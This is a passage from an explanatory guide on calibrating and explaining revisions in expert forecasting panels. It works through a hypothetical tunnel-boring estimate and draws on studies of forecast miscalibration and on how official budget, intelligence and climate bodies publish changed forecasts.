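If a panel's ranges have been too narrow, the organiser can widen new ones by a *correction factor*. In the normal model, the middle 50% of outcomes lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, and the middle 80% lies within 1.282. A panel whose 80% ranges contained the true value only half the time therefore needs ranges about 1.9 times as wide (1.282/0.674).

| Hit rate of past 80% ranges | Multiply the width by |
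|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3.3 |

Widening the tunnel's fourth range of 34 to 46 months by a factor of 1.9 would give about 29 to 51 months. That is close to the width the evidence supported, but it would still have missed 64 months because widening the range leaves its midpoint at 40 months, which was too low.

Ten answers are too few to set the factor. Five hits out of ten are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the right factor could be 1 or more than 5. Fifty hits out of 100 narrow the factor to between 1.5 and 2.5. If the hit rate falls from round to round, later rounds need a larger factor. The organiser should also keep the stated ranges next to the corrected ones. If members hear about the correction and widen their own ranges, the old factor will make the corrected ranges too wide.

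### Whether forecasters correct themselves

A correction factor would be unnecessary if people widened their ranges enough after missing. The best evidence on this comes from a long-running survey that asks American finance chiefs for an 80% range for the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year, so each answer concerns a new quantity. Ben-David and colleagues found that the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) later analysed 14,800 forecasts and put the figure at 31.5%.

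The executives' average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%, but their ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.3 percentage points wide when the record since 1950 implied a width of 40.6. Dividing 40.6 by 14.3 gives a correction factor of 2.8, close to the 3.2 that the normal model gives for a hit rate of 31.5%.

The forecasts aren't fully independent, because everyone who answers in the same quarter is predicting the same return. For example, all 280 executives who answered in early 2008 missed because of the financial crisis. But only 3.5% of all the ranges were as wide as past returns would justify, and that finding doesn't depend on any one crash.

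Boutros and colleagues then followed executives who answered again a year later, after seeing how their first forecast had turned out. Those who had missed widened their next range by an average of 2 points, from about 12 to 14. Those who had hit narrowed theirs by 5.6 points. About 70% had missed, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Some of the widening may not have been learning, because people are more likely to miss when they happen to state an unusually narrow range, and their next range will probably be wider anyway.

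Experience did not help the executives correct their ranges. They widened their range by 3 points after missing on their first response, but by the ninth response they no longer widened it after a miss. Those who began with the narrowest ranges, under 10 points, hardly reacted to a miss, while those who began with ranges above 20 points widened them by more than 7. Boutros and colleagues suggest that people who start out too sure of how much the market varies give too little weight to each surprise and become more certain with every forecast. Even the executives who widened their range after a miss hit only 29% of the time on their next attempt, compared with 19% for those who did not. A city whose panel has just missed badly should therefore calculate the correction itself, because the panel's next range will probably still be too narrow.

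## How to explain an abrupt shift to the group

When the tunnel panel's range moved from 34–46 months to 48–80 in its fifth round, the city had to rethink its budget and opening date. Officials will want to know why the estimate changed so much, and so will the panel's members, who may each know only their own reasons for revising.

### What should trigger an explanation

The organiser should decide in advance which changes need an explanation, because it is easy to call a large change normal after it has happened. For a panel like this one, three triggers should be enough:

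- the new midpoint falls outside the previous range
- the width changes by a factor of 1.5 or more in either direction
- the range narrows, but the evidence log has no new item that could justify it.

The second and third tunnel rounds meet none of these conditions. Their ranges narrowed by a factor of about 1.4, and each followed a new survey. The fourth round meets two, because its range narrowed by a factor of 1.7 and the log contained nothing new about the ground. In the fifth round, the midpoint jumped outside the old range, and the new range was 2.7 times as wide.

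The factor of 1.5 is a working choice, and no study supports that exact number. One survey as informative as everything the panel already knew should narrow its range by a factor of 1.4, so this threshold lets the panel learn that much without a special explanation. A factor of 1.25 would have flagged every tunnel round. A panel with a longer record could use the usual size of its own revisions to set its threshold. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the British government's official budget forecasts, reports this figure in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). Its forecast of borrowing three years ahead has changed by £18 billion on average since the pandemic, before counting new policies, so a change of £13 billion in October 2026 was not unusual.

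Correct updates will sometimes set off the triggers too, so a request for an explanation doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. In the normal model, a survey as informative as the panel's existing knowledge should move the midpoint outside the old 80% range about 7% of the time.

Sudden narrowing needs explaining as much as sudden widening, but people seldom ask about it because it looks like progress. If asked to explain the narrowing after the fourth round, the organiser would have had to write that the range had shrunk by 40% because permits and contracts were on schedule, and someone would probably have objected.

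### Finding the cause

The organiser should first rule out a clerical error or a changed question. A member may have typed 84 instead of 48, or answered a different question, such as how long it will be until trains can run. The organiser should correct any error openly. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, does this on its website. CBO (2026) gives the date of each correction to its February projections and lists the changes to the report at the end, so readers can tell a corrected mistake from a changed forecast.

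The next step is to ask each member privately what changed their mind, before the panel discusses it. If the panel talks first, everyone may adopt the most confident person's account. Even private answers can agree only because the members share an anchor. The reason code in the record helps, but "new evidence" does not explain how many months the evidence added. It is therefore useful to ask what range the member would have given if the borehole had found nothing. O'Hagan warns that people find such hypothetical questions hard, so the answer will be rough.

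### Dividing the shift among its causes

Suppose the answers reveal two causes. In September 2027, the panel expected 36 months of ordinary boring plus 4 months for 200 metres of broken ground, at 2 months per 100 metres, for a total of 40 months. The borehole raised the expected length of broken ground to 700 metres. It also led members to reread the records of the first test bores, and they decided that broken ground would take 4 months per 100 metres. The new estimate is 36 + 7 × 4 = 64 months.

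To find how much each cause contributed, the organiser changes one at a time and recalculates the estimate.

| Order of the changes | Estimate after the first change | Due to new evidence | Due to reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence first | 36 + 7 × 2 = 50 | 10 months | 14 months |
| Reinterpretation first | 36 + 2 × 4 = 44 | 20 months | 4 months |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because each extra metre of broken ground adds more time if the machine bores it more slowly. The organiser can report both results or their averages, which are 15 months for the evidence and 9 for the reinterpretation. With three causes, there would be six possible orders to average.

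A change in membership works the same way, though it played no part here because all six members answered both times. But suppose one member with a midpoint of 30 months had retired after the fourth round, leaving five who averaged 42. If those five now averaged 64, the retirement would account for 2 months of the shift and the other causes for 22. To calculate the effect of the other causes first, the organiser would need to know how the retired member would have responded to the borehole. Removing the effect of membership first is therefore simplest, and the organiser can do this by comparing only people who answered both times.

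Official forecasters publish breakdowns like this. In October 2026, the OBR explained, in billions of pounds, how its forecasts of government borrowing had changed since March.

| | 2027–28 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| March forecast | 96.5 | 63.4 |
| Underlying changes | +8.5 | +13.0 |
| Direct effects of new policies | +3.5 | −4.1 |
| Indirect effects of new policies | +3.5 | +1.4 |
| October forecast | 112.0 | 73.8 |

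The second column is out by 0.1 because of rounding. The OBR always completes a forecast without the new policies before adding them. This order keeps the shares comparable between forecasts, though another might divide the change differently.

A small net change can result from large changes that offset each other. The underlying change of £13 billion for 2029–30 combines almost £30 billion of extra spending with £17 billion of extra revenue, and higher inflation contributed to both. A tunnel estimate could likewise stay at 40 months because favourable findings from one survey offset unfavourable findings from another, so the organiser should ask for reasons even when the midpoint has hardly moved.

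The choice of categories matters as much as the order. Between January 2025 and February 2026, CBO raised its projection of total US deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion. It attributes the main changes to particular events: a tax and spending law added $4.7 trillion, immigration measures added $0.5 trillion, and higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion. *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), from the budget watchdog the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, divides the same revision by type. New laws added $3.4 trillion, changes in the economy added $0.7 trillion, and "technical changes" subtracted $2.7 trillion. Most of the tariff revenue is in the technical category, which a reader could easily mistake for adjustments to a model. The tunnel panel should therefore name the borehole, not just report "new evidence".

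### What the group needs to know

The group needs to know the old range, the new range and the cause of the change. It also needs to know what the old range missed, who disagrees and what would reverse the change. Several institutions already publish much of this information.

The current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires American intelligence analysts to state whether a major judgement is new, consistent with earlier published analysis or a change from it. They must make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgement, without using stock phrases. Daily reports need to mention only changes. Analysts should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies and, where appropriate, name signs that would alter the judgement. The National Intelligence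 University traces the directive partly to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which expressed confidence without explaining it.

The directive covers nearly everything the tunnel group needs, but it does not define how large a change must be to require an explanation. Because it is a rule, it is also not evidence that analysts comply or that they become more accurate by explaining changes.

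The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) explains its changes through *traceable accounts*, which let readers follow a conclusion back to the evidence. For example, the IPCC's 2007 report gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Its 2013 report widened the range by lowering the bottom end to 1.5°C. The 2021 report gave a likely range half as wide, 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

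The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* explain the latest narrowing in one sentence, citing better knowledge of climate processes, evidence from past climates and the climate's response to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. References in curly brackets lead readers to the relevant chapter sections, as the IPCC's *Technical Summary* explains. The IPCC also gives separate confidence levels for the two ends of the wider "very likely" range, with high confidence in the lower end, 2°C, but only medium confidence in the upper end, 5°C. The tunnel's log numbers can serve as the same kind of reference with almost no extra work. Readers can then trace the reasons for a narrower range, but they still have to judge whether those reasons are good enough.

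Economic forecasters have also explained changes of mind at length. In November 2025, the OBR cut its forecast of Britain's long-run productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. In a box in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), the OBR explains that the old figure relied on a recovery after the pandemic and the energy crisis. Earlier data had seemed to show that recovery beginning, but newer data did not. The OBR also compares the cut with a larger one in 2017 and with other forecasters' figures, and describes how growth could instead be 1.5% or 0.5%. A separate paper on forecasting productivity gives the full reasoning. However, the OBR does not say in the box what result would make it raise its forecast again.

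CBO goes further. Its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* calculates how much each of four less favourable economic scenarios would add to the deficit over ten years. The amounts range from $166 billion to $379 billion. Readers can therefore see in advance how much bad economic news would change the projection.

### The note after the fifth round

The tunnel panel's note can be much shorter than these documents. In this version, the organiser has invented nothing to make the panel look better.

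> **Tunnel estimate: what changed in January 2028**
>
> The panel now gives an 80% range of 48 to 80 months for the digging, with a midpoint of 64. In September it gave 34 to 46 months, with a midpoint of 40. On 12 January, a borehole found a fault (log item 6), and the panel now expects about 700 metres of broken ground instead of 200. Members also reread the first test bores and now think broken ground will take twice as long to bore through as they had assumed. The borehole accounts for roughly 15 of the extra 24 months and the rereading for 9, though the split depends on the order of the calculation. September's range was too narrow for what the panel knew at the time. The panel had narrowed it from 20 months wide to 12 after a memo that contained nothing new about the rock. The evidence supported a width of about 23 months, or roughly 29 to 51. Even that range would have missed the new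 midpoint, because nobody had drilled where the fault is. Member C disagrees with the new estimate, thinks the fault is narrow, and gives a range of 42 to 66 months. The drilling firm will bore two more holes in April. If they show only 200 metres of broken ground, the estimate will fall to about 44 months. If they show 1,000 metres, it will rise to about 76.

The third paragraph separates two failures. In September, the panel could not have known about the fault, but it could have noticed that it had learned nothing about the rock since March. If the note blamed everything on the borehole, the panel would have no reason to change how it sets its ranges.

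### Why a panel may resist changing its estimate

A panel may resist publishing such a note, or even making the change, because it wants to look consistent. Burgeno and Joslyn describe an example in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020). In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday, the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but the forecasters did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and people criticised the forecast as a gross exaggeration.

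The users of a forecast may also prefer it to stay stable. In 2025, the OBR reviewed its main assumptions over the summer, partly to reduce changes between forecasts and help the government plan. Reducing changes is reasonable if it removes noise, but harmful if it delays a response to real news. *Trend setters* (2025), by the British think tank Resolution Foundation, notes that, outside the pandemic, the OBR had not made a big change to its medium-term productivity forecast since 2017. The gap could reflect patience with noisy data or reluctance to give up an old view, and it is impossible to tell which from the forecasts alone. The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers. A tunnel panel could keep a similar log of what city officials say to its members between rounds.

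Members may also defer to a confident colleague. Collecting answers privately helps prevent this, and the organiser can present the reasons without names before the discussion begins. Directive 203 addresses a related problem by warning analysts not to let earlier judgements unduly constrain them when new developments call for a change.

People who widen their ranges may lose standing because they seem to know less than the others. Suppose one member had kept a range of 28 to 52 months in the fourth round while the panel stated 34 to 46. If the digging takes 64 months, that member's interval score will be 144, better than the panel's 192. If it takes 42 months, the member will look worse, with a score of 24 against the panel's 12. Judging members over many questions helps, as does asking anyone who narrows a range for reasons, so that those who widen theirs are not the only ones who have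 to explain themselves.

### Small steps and sudden discoveries

The best-known evidence for revising in small steps comes from the forecasting tournament that Moore and colleagues studied. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 of its forecasters, who worked alone on 481 questions. The average revision was 20 percentage points, and the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. On the Brier scale, where lower scores are better, the researchers' model predicted a score of 0.33 for someone who typically revised by 10 points and 0.39 for someone who typically revised by 31.

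People who revised by small amounts were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. When the researchers shrank everyone's revisions by up to 30% in a simulation, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, and only 25% with smaller ones. Atanasov and colleagues therefore warn against simply advising people to make small updates. The tournament's training led people to revise by smaller amounts, but it included no instruction to do so. The tunnel panel's first four rounds also showed that small revisions don't prove skill.

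How far an estimate should move depends on the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example, the panel expects 38 months in sound rock and 58 with a fault, and gives a fault a 10% chance, so its estimate is 40 months. A vague hint that is 1.5 times as likely if there is a fault should raise that chance to 14% and the estimate by about one month. A core sample that is 99 times as likely if there is a fault should raise the chance to 92% and the estimate by about 16 months. An essay on the website Read the Sequences recommends shifting a belief "downward a little" after contrary evidence, but that advice concerns "an iota or two" of evidence, which is closer to the hint than to the core sample.

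If the panel deliberately moved its estimate by only 4 months a round, it would need six rounds to get from 40 to 64. With a round every six months, it would reach 64 two and a half years after its first step, by which time the machine would have been digging for two years. Until then, the city would plan with figures the panel no longer believed. The estimate would also drift in a predictable direction, which is the fault Nordhaus found in economic forecasts.

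Atanasov and colleagues note that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, which release a few highly informative results. They doubt this undermines their findings on politics, because the tournament covered sudden events such as the Arab Spring. Before the machine starts, a tunnelling project may be more like a clinical trial, since months can pass without news until one borehole changes the estimate.

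### How audiences receive a changed forecast

Burgeno and Joslyn tested whether changing a forecast reduces trust. In three experiments, students at the University of Washington advised schools whether to close because of snow. They saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, gave their advice, then learned how much snow had fallen on Wednesday. They rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. The experiments included 363, 162 and 158 students after exclusions.

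| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust when the forecast changed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Loss of trust when the forecast was wrong | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Trust in a forecast that changed and was right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Trust in a forecast that stayed the same and was wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Changing the forecast reduced students' trust somewhat, but being wrong reduced it more. Students trusted a changed forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong, although the difference was not statistically significant in the third experiment. This supports changing a forecast when better information arrives, but the forecaster does not know at the time whether the new estimate will be right.

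The students also responded sensibly when the forecast changed. Their estimates followed Tuesday's forecast far more closely than Monday's. In the first experiment, they expected a slightly wider range of snowfall after a changed forecast, 3.5 inches compared with 3.4 after an unchanged one. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was well below the level for closing schools, they advised closing 23% of the time after a change, compared with 9% without one.

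Burgeno and Joslyn cite other research suggesting that people expect a revision to continue in the same direction. City officials who see the tunnel estimate rise from 40 to 64 months may assume it will soon pass 80. The note should therefore list which results would lower the estimate and which would raise it.

This evidence is weak guidance for an expert panel, because the students made decisions about imaginary schools and the forecasts changed by an inch or two of snow. Half of the students in the first experiment also saw a probability of heavy snow, which made no significant difference, but the probabilities were unreliable. None of the three experiments gave students an explanation for the change, so we can't tell from them whether an honest note restores trust or whether admitting an old mistake reduces trust further. The organiser can check the note by asking a few officials who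 have read it to state the new range, the reason for the change and what would change the range again. If they can't, the organiser should rewrite the note before the next round.
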